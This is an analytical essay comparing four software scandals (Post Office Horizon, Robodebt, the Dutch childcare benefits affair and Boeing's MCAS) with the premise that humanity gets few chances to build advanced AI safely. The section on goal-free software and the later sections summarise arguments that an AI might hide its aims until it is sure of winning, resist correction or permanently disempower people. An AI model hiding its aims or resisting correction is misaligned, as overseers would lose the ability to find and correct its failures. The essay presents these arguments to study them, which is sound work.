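# Do the Horizon, Robodebt and similar software scandals support the claim that humanity gets few chances with advanced AI?

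## The few-chances premise and four software scandals

Between 1999 and 2020, public bodies and companies in four countries relied on automated systems that were badly wrong. A British accounting program showed money missing from post offices where nobody had taken any. An Australian calculation assigned debts to welfare recipients who had reported their pay honestly. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag parents claiming childcare benefits as suspected fraudsters, and flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX brought down two airliners. The organisations in charge kept each system running for months or years after it began to do harm, until courts, parliaments, regulators or campaigners forced them to change what they were doing.

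Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI assume the few-chances premise, which is that humanity gets only one try, or a few, at building advanced AI safely, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to try again. The software in the four scandals had no goals of its own and did not try to stay switched on, yet institutions took years to correct it. They may well do worse against software that resists correction. But they did correct all four systems, and the premise concerns failures that nobody can correct.

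### What the premise claims, and why it matters

The best-known statement of the premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. His 2022 list *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or outdo people across most intellectual work. He argues that engineers have to get such a system right on the "first critical try", meaning the first deployment in which people could not recover from failure or learn from it afterwards. The failure he has in mind is extinction, in which an AI with aims its builders did not intend kills everyone.

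Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to this one point. He does not think safe AI is impossible in principle, and he expects that with a century of work and unlimited retries, people would learn which ideas work. Made-up numbers show how much the retries matter. Suppose each attempt independently has a 90% chance of failing. With one attempt, humanity succeeds 10% of the time. With ten it succeeds about 65% of the time, and with 44 about 99%. Real engineers would do better, since they learn from each failure.

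So a person can be very pessimistic about how hard the problem is and still expect things to turn out fine, provided that people get to try again. The few-chances premise removes that reason for optimism. If the premise is false, a system that merely errs is survivable, because people notice the harm, switch the system off, compensate whoever they can and build the next version with more care.

The few-chances premise is not frightening on its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the drinker could not learn from a fatal dose of poison. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower. The worry about AI therefore depends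 on a further claim, that people will not learn enough about strong systems by practising on weaker ones. Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to disempower humanity if it tried. Before then, people can still learn from failures, and might even catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what went wrong.

Yudkowsky accepts that people will learn from weaker systems, but he argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that a project can allow only one chance even when most of its parts allow many. A founder can redesign a shoe as often as she likes, but her company usually gets one launch before the money or the staff run out.

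### Why software without goals is the hard case

Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe usually include a reason why attempts to correct it would fail. An AI that wants something has a motive to stop people from changing or disabling it, because either would leave it with less of what it wants. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects such a system to show no sign of its real aims until it is almost certain of winning. If he is right, people might get no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

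Accounting software is the hard case for the few-chances premise because its operators can switch it off whenever they choose, and its code contains no plan to stop them. For the premise to hold here, something other than resistance from the software would have to keep people from correcting its failures.

One reason a software failure can last is that managers defend the faulty system, because they have staked money and reputations on it or because admitting the fault would expose them to claims. When harm continues because people protect the system, the failure is an institution-sustained failure.

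The other place is bad luck, when a fault happens to break the means of repair. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA could update by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent it new battery software, which accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. No hostile intelligence was involved, but NASA lost only one old lander, and its engineers survived to think about what had gone wrong.

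### What the four systems got wrong

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, had bugs that could make a branch's accounts come up short when no cash was missing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as evidence of theft, fraud or false accounting by the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. It prosecuted 736 people by the count of Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, and over 900 by that of the Economics Observatory, a British site where researchers answer policy questions. Investigators, lawyers and judges also relied on Horizon. Courts in England presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. The Economics Observatory explains that the defendants could not get the internal records, including known error logs, that might have supplied this evidence. Nobody seems to have explicitly cited the presumption in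 these cases, but the sub-postmasters still bore the burden of showing that Horizon was faulty.

The Dutch case looks less like a bug. The Tax Authority used a risk-detection algorithm to find fraud among people receiving childcare benefits. According to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), the authority wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The algorithm disproportionately targeted members of ethnic minorities who held a second nationality. But much of the damage came from a zero-tolerance policy, under which officials demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros and added fines of up to 100% of the supposed fraud. Under the same policy, a better algorithm would still have ruined some innocent people, though fewer.

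Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it had pitched up too steeply, and it used only one sensor at a time. It acted on false readings on a flight in Indonesia in 2018 and another in Ethiopia in 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had relied on the design, the American regulator had certified it, and airlines had bought the aircraft with a pilots' manual that did not describe the program.

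Of the four systems, only MCAS seemed to the pilots to be resisting them. The Indonesian crew brought the nose up more than twenty times, and the program kept pushing it down. But MCAS was a simple rule acting repeatedly on a bad sensor reading, and it had no way to prevent pilots from cutting power to its motor with two switches. The Ethiopian crew used those switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they appear to have turned the power back on.

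Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used faulty arithmetic to compare the pay people had reported with the pay on their tax records.

### How averaging invented income

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held pay figures for the whole year. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, the department spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. Where the share was larger, it asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded money back.

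Suppose a worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no pay. She correctly reports zero income for each fortnight on benefits. Her pay for the year is 13 × A$1,300 = A$16,900, an average of A$650 over the year's 26 fortnights.

| | Fortnights 1–13 (in work) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefits) | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$0 | A$16,900 |
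| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$650 | A$650 | A$16,900 |
| Pay she reported per fortnight | No claim, so no report | A$0 | |
| Apparently undeclared | Nothing to compare | A$650 | A$8,450 |

The yearly total is correct, but averaging has moved half of it into months when she earned nothing, so A$8,450 appears undeclared. The department would have demanded only part of that, because benefits fall by less than a dollar for each dollar earned. If, to simplify, they fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned, she would get a bill for A$4,225 that she did not owe.

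The method works only for people whose pay hardly varies. If a person is on benefits all year, reports truthfully every fortnight and has uneven pay, at least one fortnight must fall below their average, and the comparison will wrongly show undeclared income in that fortnight. The department often averaged over whatever employment period the employer had given, according to a description of the process reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a body representing independent contractors. With the exact dates of the job in the example, the calculation would have put A$1,300 in each of the 13 working fortnights and nothing in the others, producing no false debt. But this approach depends on accurate dates, and it does not help a casual worker whose hours change within a single job.

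Casual and irregular work was normal. From 2010–11 to 2018–19, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments and around 5% of those on the unemployment benefit Newstart had stable income over a financial year, according to Department of Social Services figures on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

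The request for proof made matters worse because recipients had to do the paperwork to correct the department's error. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a casual job that had ended five years earlier.

Robodebt's code did what its designers had specified, and so did MCAS. Of the four systems, only Horizon was faulty in the everyday sense of having bugs. This matters for the comparison with AI because Yudkowsky also fears a system that works very well at the wrong thing. Robodebt is also a good example of a failure sustained by an institution, and all the deception in it came from people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints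 against government, when he looked into the scheme.

### What it means to correct a failure

Saying that all four failures were eventually corrected leaves out what was stopped and how long that took. Stopping means ending the system's harmful operation, which does not always require scrapping the software. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures but kept using Horizon in its branches, and the 737 MAX flies today with a modified MCAS. The correction time is the time from the first harm until the harmful operation ends.

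Redress means overturning the wrong decisions and paying the people they harmed. It can come before the harmful practice stops, or even if it never does. While Robodebt was running, some recipients went to an appeals tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records numerous decisions there against income averaging, but the scheme continued. For everyone else, redress came after the practice stopped. The government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone and, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, decided only in 2020 to reduce the averaged debts to zero. The refunds came to A$746 million for some 381,000 people, a figure that Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, take from the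 same inquiry.

From here on, "correction" means stopping and redress together. It does not include restoration, which would put people back where they would have been without the system. Restoration is often impossible even when redress is complete. A refund with interest can come close to restoring someone who paid a false debt of a few hundred dollars and thought little more about it, but no payment comes close for a sub-postmaster who went to prison, lost the shop and saw their marriage fail.

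Deaths and years in prison are irreversible for the people who suffer them. All of the scandals caused some people irreversible harm, which calling the scandals "corrected" can obscure. The few-chances premise, however, concerns irrecoverable losses, after which a whole society can no longer change course. The two 737 MAX crashes killed all 346 people on board, but regulators around the world were still able to ground the aircraft.

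They could do so because they stood outside the failure. In each scandal, the faulty system left some corrector intact, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator or a campaign. An irrecoverable loss would have to disable or outmatch the correctors as well. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with France in 1940, whose generals got no second attempt at the defences that Germany had gone around. France's loss was not final, because it had allies beyond the German army's reach who came back four years later, but humanity as a whole has no allies elsewhere. The loss would not have to involve mass death either. On Carlsmith's definition, it would be enough for AI systems to disempower people permanently, even if everyone survived.

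## Why slow correction is read as support for the premise

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide 135 days after the first crash, which was the quickest correction of the four. The Australian government ran Robodebt for more than four years. The Dutch tax authority demanded ruinous repayments from parents for about ten years, and the Post Office prosecuted people using Horizon's figures for thirteen years. In every case, somebody who worked for the organisation, supplied it or advised it had reason to expect trouble before the harm began.

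Supporters of the few-chances premise can argue from these delays that if institutions need years to stop software that they can switch off and, with some effort, understand, they have little margin for error with AI that acts faster than a committee can meet or whose workings nobody can read. Such an AI would not even have to resist correction, because its failure could become permanent while the people in charge were still insisting that nothing was wrong.

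Nobody seems to have argued this in full from these scandals. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith come nearest. Yudkowsky illustrates having a single chance with a Mars lander, a shoe company and the French army. Carlsmith asks how much people can learn before an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and a slow institution would presumably learn less in that time. The facts about the delays come mostly from official inquiries. The argument from those facts to AI is a reconstruction of what a defender of the premise could say.

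### How long each correction took

Correction time depends on what counts as the first harm and what counts as stopping it. For Horizon and the Dutch benefits scandal, those choices change the measured time by years.

| Case | First harm | First evidence inside | First public warning | Harmful operation stopped | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999–2000 | Before September 1999, at the supplier | 2009, when sub-postmasters formed a campaign group | Autumn 2013, for Post Office prosecutions | At least 13 years |
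| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2009 | 2009, in legal advice | 2010–11, in a parliamentary motion about one group of parents | October to December 2019 | About 10 years |
| Robodebt | Mid-2015 | November 2014, in legal advice | By the end of 2016 | November 2019 | About 4 years 4 months |
| 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | 2012, in a simulator | 7 November 2018 | 13 March 2019 | 135 days |

Thirteen years is a minimum for Horizon. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, the Post Office began installing the system in about September 1999 and used its figures to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 until autumn 2013. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years after that. The Post Office also used the figures to make sub-postmasters pay for shortfalls under their contracts, and this continued after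 the prosecutions ended. It kept denying that Horizon produced false data until a High Court judge ruled against it in 2019. Counting up to that ruling gives about twenty years.

Fujitsu replaced the first version of Horizon in 2010 and the second in 2017, and branches still use the third. Williams began his inquiry assuming that the current version was far more reliable than the first two. He now thinks evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters may have weakened that assumption.

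Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that had never happened, and sub-postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. The Inquiry found in July 2025 that a number of Post Office employees, senior and less senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version could err in this way. Williams left the evidence for a later volume, so the finding does not settle how many knew and how many only should have known. The problem would have been hard to miss, though. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch in Oxfordshire, called the helpdesk 256 times before auditors arrived in October 2008, and says she got no meaningful help. The Post Office prosecuted her, and she went to prison.

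The dates in the Dutch childcare benefits case show how long it took to correct a rule more than an algorithm. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of Dutch MPs, examines why the treatment of parents went on so long. It describes an "all or nothing" approach, under which the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit when it found an error such as a missing signature. In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero for parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare costs. He replied that it could reclaim less and ought to judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict option arguable. The authority chose the strict option, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, let it stand.

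Several warnings followed. In late 2012 officials advised the junior finance minister against reclaiming every year's payments from one group of parents, because of the effect on them. In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry described full recovery as a very severe penalty for parents who had answered advertisements for "free childcare" without knowing that the rules forbade it. In March 2017 a technical coordinator in the benefits department wrote a memo setting out the authority's errors and arguing for compensation, but nobody told the minister about it. The Ombudsman published a damning report that August. A few weeks later the minister told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he has since called idiotic. The Council of State abandoned its old position on 23 October 2019, the government suspended forced recoveries in early November,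 and a decree of 25 December ended the rule.

Of the four systems, the tax authority's risk model is the closest to modern AI, since it learned from past applications which new ones to treat as suspect. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The MPs' remit did not cover risk profiles that included nationality. So the ten years are how long the state kept a harsh rule, and the model is known to have discriminated for only about two and a half of them.

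In November 2014, before Robodebt began, the department responsible for welfare policy received advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 on papers that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's findings by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

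The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the Department of Human Services then paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it was operating within the law, and it resumed. But the Royal Commission found that an official did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice at a meeting on 16 January, and that when the Ombudsman did receive the advice, it came with a false explanation that the department had since changed how it would use averaging. An outside corrector (a body beyond the institution with the power to force it to change) had therefore examined Robodebt within two years of its start and let it continue, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

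Sources differ on when Robodebt ended. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the end in 2020, probably because the government did not cancel the existing debts until then.

The 737 MAX had the shortest correction time, but its delay was the most deadly. The Indonesian crash killed 189 people on 29 October 2018, and the Ethiopian crash killed another 157 on 10 March 2019, 132 days later. Nine days after the first crash, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to warn pilots that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and to remind them how to cut power to the motor. The order did not name MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. In December the FAA estimated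 that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

A transport committee of the US House of Representatives reviewed Boeing's records for a 2020 report and found that the first sign of danger was much older. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

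### Where the time went

Correcting a system involves noticing the fault, admitting it and switching the system off. In these cases people noticed early, and switching off was quick once somebody with authority wanted it, so most of the lost years passed between noticing the fault and admitting it. Regulators took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. The Dutch government suspended forced recoveries about two weeks after the Council of State's ruling. Robodebt ended within about two months of the Solicitor-General's September 2019 advice that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

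The Dutch MPs give the fullest account of why correction took so long. One ministry ran the benefit and another set the policy, so each could leave the problem to the other. Ministers thought complaints concerned isolated cases or fraud, and the progress reports they received covered totals and targets. They also feared the cost of setting a precedent. When the courts upheld the rule, the authority treated its choice as legitimate and continued. At the Post Office, many sub-postmasters complained that the helpdesk had made them feel they were the only ones with a problem, which would have discouraged them from discussing it with each other. In Australia, officials hid legal advice. None of this depended on sophisticated software, and an organisation with a faulty AI system could behave in the same way.

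### What people lost in the meantime

Delay would matter less if redress could undo its effects. The 346 deaths in the two crashes are the clearest case of irreversible harm, and the only death toll in the four scandals that nobody has reason to dispute. The 157 deaths in Ethiopia came after the regulator had made its estimate of future crashes, and a grounding in December 2018 would have prevented them.

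Officials are less certain about suicides. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the families of 13 people, six of them former sub-postmasters, say their relatives took their own lives because Horizon had shown a false shortfall. The Post Office supplied the names, mostly from compensation claims and some from press reports. Williams had no medical evidence on these deaths and could not make a definitive finding about their cause, but he regards a link as a real possibility. He also thinks there may have been unreported deaths. At least 59 other people told the Inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

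The Inquiry examined only one of the deaths in any detail, that of Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port. Unexplained shortfalls began to mount there in about 2009, and his parents put in all their savings, about £62,000, to help him repay the money. In May 2013 robbers injured him at the branch, and a Post Office investigator held him partly to blame for that loss as well. In July he received notice that he would lose his contract. He died that autumn, aged 59. Horizon's figures were involved throughout, but no inquiry could neatly separate their effect on him from that of everything else that happened.

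Australia's Royal Commission found that Robodebt had led to at least three known suicides, the BBC reported in 2023, and was confident that there had been others. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, mentions only two young men, probably the two whose mothers gave evidence. Three is therefore the minimum that the commission was prepared to attribute to the scheme, while the 13 Horizon deaths are those that families attribute to Horizon. Comparing the two numbers doesn't show that Horizon caused four times as many suicides.

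One of the Australian men, aged 28, died in January 2017, the month the department paused the scheme. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that senior officials tried to distance his death from the department's processes. The department then turned the system back on.

The Horizon Inquiry thinks that about 1,000 people were convicted on Horizon evidence and that another 50 to 60, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. The commonly quoted figure is lower. *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, refers to over 700 sub-postmasters, which is close to Ng's count of 736. Most of the gap probably arises because the Inquiry also counts employees, and cases that public prosecutors brought in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Williams himself finds it difficult to be precise. Far more people lost money without going to court, and about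 10,000 were eligible to claim compensation in mid-2025.

The 381,000 people who received Robodebt refunds had all paid something. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised unlawful debts worth A$1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, gives the same figure for people told to repay money they did not owe. Some people evidently never paid the debts demanded of them. The gap between 400,000 and 526,000 is harder to explain, and may come from notices based only partly on averaging.

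The Dutch government told parliament that between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority had labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. A random check found 94% of the labels unjustified by present-day criteria, which works out at 23,500 to 33,000 people. Bouwmeester's figure of about 26,000 falls within that range. But the check also counted a label as unjustified when officials had failed to record a proper reason for it, so some of those people may have done something wrong.

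Prison and bankruptcy are harder to total, and individual cases show more clearly what redress cannot return. Harjinder Butoy ran a branch in Nottinghamshire and refused a plea bargain because he had done nothing wrong. In 2008 a court sentenced him to 39 months in prison, of which he served about 14. He went bankrupt while in prison and stayed bankrupt for ten years. He lost his business and his home and has not found a job since. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in April 2021, more than twelve years after his trial. The ruling could not give him back the years when his three children were small. Some sub-postmasters died before the courts cleared them.

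The delay harmed children too. When Janine Powell went to prison over a shortfall at her Devon branch, her ten-year-old daughter had to change schools and move in with a friend of her mother's. In the Netherlands, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024) reports that the authorities removed hundreds of children from families caught up in the benefits affair. "Hundreds" is a journalist's word, not an official count, and it is unclear how many of those children would have gone into care anyway. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) describes a couple who were still fighting to get their children back from a foster home more than four years after the government had dropped the rule.

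### From slow correction to few chances

For people who died before the errors were corrected, the premise was true on a small scale. A sub-postmaster who died in 2013 got nothing from a judgment in 2019, however complete the correction that followed. But Britain still had courts, newspapers and an angry public in 2019, and the Australian parliament could still have ended Robodebt if it had run for another ten years.

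The few-chances premise depends on whether correction takes longer than the time from the first harm to the irrecoverable loss. People can try again as long as correction comes first. The scandals provide four measurements of correction time but no measurement of the time to irrecoverable loss, because none of them was heading toward such a loss.

Whether slow correction ends in disaster depends on the missing number, which is how long a failure stays recoverable. If each failure had become irrecoverable after one year, institutions would have stopped only the 737 MAX in time. With five years they would also have stopped Robodebt, and with 25 they would have stopped all four, even on the strictest count for Horizon. Four hand-picked cases cannot give a probability, but they show that the same record of slow correction is compatible with near-certain disaster and with no disaster.

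So slowness is evidence that correction is difficult, not that it fails, since somebody eventually forced a stop in each of these cases. A defender of the premise can accept this and still argue that correcting AI would take at least as long. In the four cases, only admitting the fault was slow. With an AI whose workings nobody understands, noticing the fault could also take years, and so could switching the system off if it resisted. The institution would presumably be no keener to admit its mistake than the Post Office was. On this view, correction can take thirteen years even when noticing the fault and switching off the system are easy.

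That is a good argument for expecting trouble, but the lower limit isn't secure, because how long it takes to admit a fault depends a great deal on who suffers from it and how visibly. Sub-postmasters, welfare recipients and parents on low incomes each faced, more or less alone, an organisation that suspected them of dishonesty. The people on the two aircraft died suddenly and in public, nobody suspected them of anything, and admission came much faster. A large-scale AI failure might look more like an air crash than like a shortfall in a village post office, and governments might then act within days.

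The defender's best reply is that the regulator waited for a second crash, 132 days after the first, before it grounded the aircraft, even though 189 people had died and the whole industry was watching. The wait was tolerable only in the sense that the second crash was no worse than the first. And if Yudkowsky is right about AI that hides its aims, there may be no visible first failure to learn from.

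Outside bodies also failed to correct these errors before they eventually succeeded, and this supports the pessimistic reading more than the length of the delays does. English courts convicted sub-postmasters on Horizon's figures for thirteen years. The Dutch Council of State upheld the childcare benefits rule for most of a decade, the Australian Ombudsman cleared Robodebt, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX and left it flying after the first crash. The public was less safe than the number of oversight bodies would have led people to expect, because several of them relied on information from the organisation they were supposed to check. An AI developer's regulator could easily depend on the developer in the same way.

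The few-chances premise also requires showing that some AI failure would become irrecoverable before institutions could admit it and act. That could happen if the failure were very fast, or if it were slow but removed the people able to correct it, so that nobody had the power to stop it by the time people agreed something was wrong. Officials in Canberra weakened oversight somewhat when they misled the Ombudsman, but he kept his office and his powers, and the government's own lawyer reached the opposite conclusion two and a half years later. A slow AI failure would have to leave nobody like that lawyer in a position to be heard. Whether it could do so depends on what AI systems become able to do, which no inquiry into Horizon or Robodebt can establish.

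## Why eventual correction is read as evidence against the premise

Opponents of the few-chances premise can cite the same four scandals. Each organisation eventually stopped the harmful operation, and a court, a parliament or an official inquiry declared that the organisation had been in the wrong. None of the systems reduced its country's power to change course. For example, British voters, judges and MPs had as much authority after Horizon as before it.

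The 737 MAX comes closest to a literal second try. American regulators grounded it for 20 months while Boeing rewrote MCAS, which now compares two sensors instead of relying on one and pushes the nose down only once each time it triggers. If people could withdraw and fix a dangerous AI system in the same way, they would get a second attempt and probably many more.

Bouwmeester compares the Dutch case with Norway, where the welfare agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments and 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud, and with Michigan, where an automated system made 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud. He also mentions Ireland, where the state unlawfully charged elderly people in care for nearly three decades. All of these scandals came to light, but a list of known scandals leaves out any that nobody discovered.

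### How each correction came about

Sub-postmasters tried for years to expose Horizon, without success. In 2016 a group of 555 people, most of them sub-postmasters, took the Post Office to the High Court, according to the official notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024). In March 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled against the Post Office on its contracts, and the Post Office then asked him to step down from the case. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), the claimants' barristers, record in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the request interrupted the trial about the software and failed.

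Fraser could study Fujitsu's internal documents about known bugs, which the criminal courts had lacked. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to his judgment, lists the faults and the years in which branches experienced them. The Post Office eventually argued that its own internal records of Horizon's shortcomings were mistaken. Fraser found that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and only slightly more robust for some years afterwards. According to the transcript of the final hearing, the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019), he also had "very grave concerns" about whether Fujitsu employees had told earlier courts the truth, and he sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

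The Post Office settled the case on 11 December (Post Office 2019), five days before Fraser delivered the judgment. Its lawyers had held a draft of the judgment since 28 November. The settlement was worth £57.75 million, but lawyers and the investors who had funded the claim took most of it, leaving the claimants roughly £20,000 each.

Clearing people's names took longer. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions that an independent review body had referred to it. Appeals worked poorly for hundreds of cases because each person had to come forward, and many had died or wanted nothing more to do with the courts. Each appeal also needed evidence that the conviction was unsafe, and in many cases that evidence no longer existed.

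In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about the campaign. Nine days after the first episode, the Prime Minister promised a law to quash the convictions. Parliament cleared hundreds of people at once on 24 May 2024, and the government announced it the same day in *Post Office (Horizon) Convictions Quashed* (2024). The law applies to people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland convicted of offences, such as theft or false accounting, allegedly committed while they worked in a branch that used Horizon. Nobody had to show that Horizon's figures were wrong in their own case, so Parliament accepted that it might clear a few guilty people to clear the innocent ones. The law left out anyone whose appeal had already failed.

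Robodebt also ended through litigation. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged a debt in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken. The department dropped her debt too, but it still owed her a small amount of interest on the refund, so the case could continue. While this litigation was pending, the government asked the Solicitor-General for the advice that ended the scheme. On 27 November 2019, eight days after announcing the change, it consented to a court order declaring the demand on Amato invalid.

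A class action began the same year and led to a first settlement in 2020. The larger payment came only after a new government set up a Royal Commission, whose hearings showed how much officials had known about the legal problem. The claimants could thus pursue the same legal claim again with better evidence.

In the Netherlands, some of the people who ended the scandal had helped to prolong it. For years the Council of State overruled lower courts that wanted to treat parents more leniently, then changed its interpretation of the law in October 2019. Parliament had unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law in 2013, within six months of debating a fraud by a Bulgarian gang, although the junior finance minister had warned that the law could hurt innocent people. A few MPs, most prominently Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, but ministers routinely withheld documents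 from them, arguing that the documents contained officials' personal opinions on policy.

Parliament's inquiry did not stop the harm, because the government had already dropped the rule. Its report of December 2020 concluded that officials had violated "fundamental principles of the rule of law". Within a week, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as harmed, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. The resignation was more an admission of responsibility than a change of power, since an election was due two months later and Mark Rutte, the prime minister who had resigned, went on to lead the next government.

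The 737 MAX is the only one of these cases in which correction did not require a lawsuit. China grounded the aircraft the day after the Ethiopian crash, and Britain, the European Union and many other countries followed on 12 March 2019. That evening the FAA still saw no reason to ground it. Satellite tracking then suggested that the Ethiopian flight and the earlier Lion Air flight had moved up and down in a similar way, and Canada and the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March. A single worldwide regulator that reasoned like the FAA might have taken longer to ground it.

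### What the correctors had in common

None of the bodies that forced a correction needed the faulty system to do its work. The High Court did not run on Horizon, so the Post Office could not shut the court down by controlling the software. The Federal Court could likewise decide whether a debt was lawful without using the department's computer.

Being outside the institution was not enough, however. The criminal courts were outside the Post Office, but their evidence came from Horizon and from Fujitsu's witnesses. Correction began when an outside body obtained information that the institution had not selected. Fraser got the bug records, and aviation regulators got satellite tracking data that did not come from Boeing. In Australia, the government's own lawyer gave an honest opinion once a court case made the question unavoidable. The Dutch Council of State needed no new facts, because it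 had misread the law, and it corrected that mistake itself.

Institutions also tended to concede just before they would have lost. The Post Office and the Australian government both conceded within days of a court's decision, which suggests they were responding to the court's power and would have carried on without it. Correction therefore depended on somebody bringing the case and paying for it. If the 555 claimants against the Post Office had not found investors willing to risk money on their claim, the trial would probably never have happened.

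A country with several bodies that can correct a faulty system has several chances to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that each body has only a 30% chance of catching the fault. If five bodies look at it independently, all five will miss it about 17% of the time. The real bodies were less independent, since an ombudsman and a tribunal may both rely on what the same department tells them. But in these cases later bodies could still correct the system after earlier ones had failed, and a supporter of the hopeful reading can fairly say that this is how a resilient society ought to work.

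None of this got rid of Horizon itself. In June 2026 the Post Office had still not signed part of the contract to replace it, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

### Redress so far

Correction includes redress, and governments are still working through claims, so nobody can yet call every scandal corrected.

| Case | Money | People | Still outstanding |
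|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About £1,731 million paid by 30 September 2026 | Over 14,000 claimants paid | 13% of claims received |
| Robodebt | About A$2.4 billion in all, including a settlement of A$475 million in September 2025 | More than 440,000 affected | Individual shares of the 2025 settlement, when the government announced it |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About €6.9 billion spent by the end of 2025, out of €11.6 billion set aside | 43,753 parents recognised as harmed | 8,703 objections at the end of 2025, and about 15,700 claims for extra losses in March 2026 |

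The Horizon total comes from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government's monthly figures, *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), show that total payments rose from £1,176 million in August 2025 to £1,666 million in July 2026, so about 30% of the money had gone out in the last eleven months. New claims were still arriving, including 413 in July for the scheme that covers shortfalls. At the end of that month, 1,326 claimants in this scheme were waiting for a decision and 1,023 had not accepted their offers.

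Not all of the people who forced the correction have received their money either. Of the 555 who sued, 63 still had unsettled claims in July 2026, more than six and a half years after Fraser's judgment. Some of them had not yet applied to the right scheme.

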